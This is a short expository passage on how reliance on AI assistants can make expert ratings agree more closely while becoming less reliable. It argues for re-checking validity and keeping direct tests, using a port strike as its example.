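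Expert ratings could change in the same way. If five experts make independent errors that are typically 1 point, their average will typically be wrong by about 0.45 points. If all five ask the same AI assistant about the country and copy its answer, their average will be wrong by as much as the assistant is. The experts would agree more closely, so the published range would probably shrink even though the ratings had become less reliable.

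Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and they warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. An institution that adopts AI also becomes a new context, although its name and statistics may look the same.

As a precaution, researchers can keep repeating a direct test alongside the indicator that is easier to collect. At the port, they could record both how many dockers belong to the union and how many ships leave on time during each strike. If a strike that used to delay nine ships in ten later delayed only one in ten, they would know that the membership figures no longer indicated the same influence as before.
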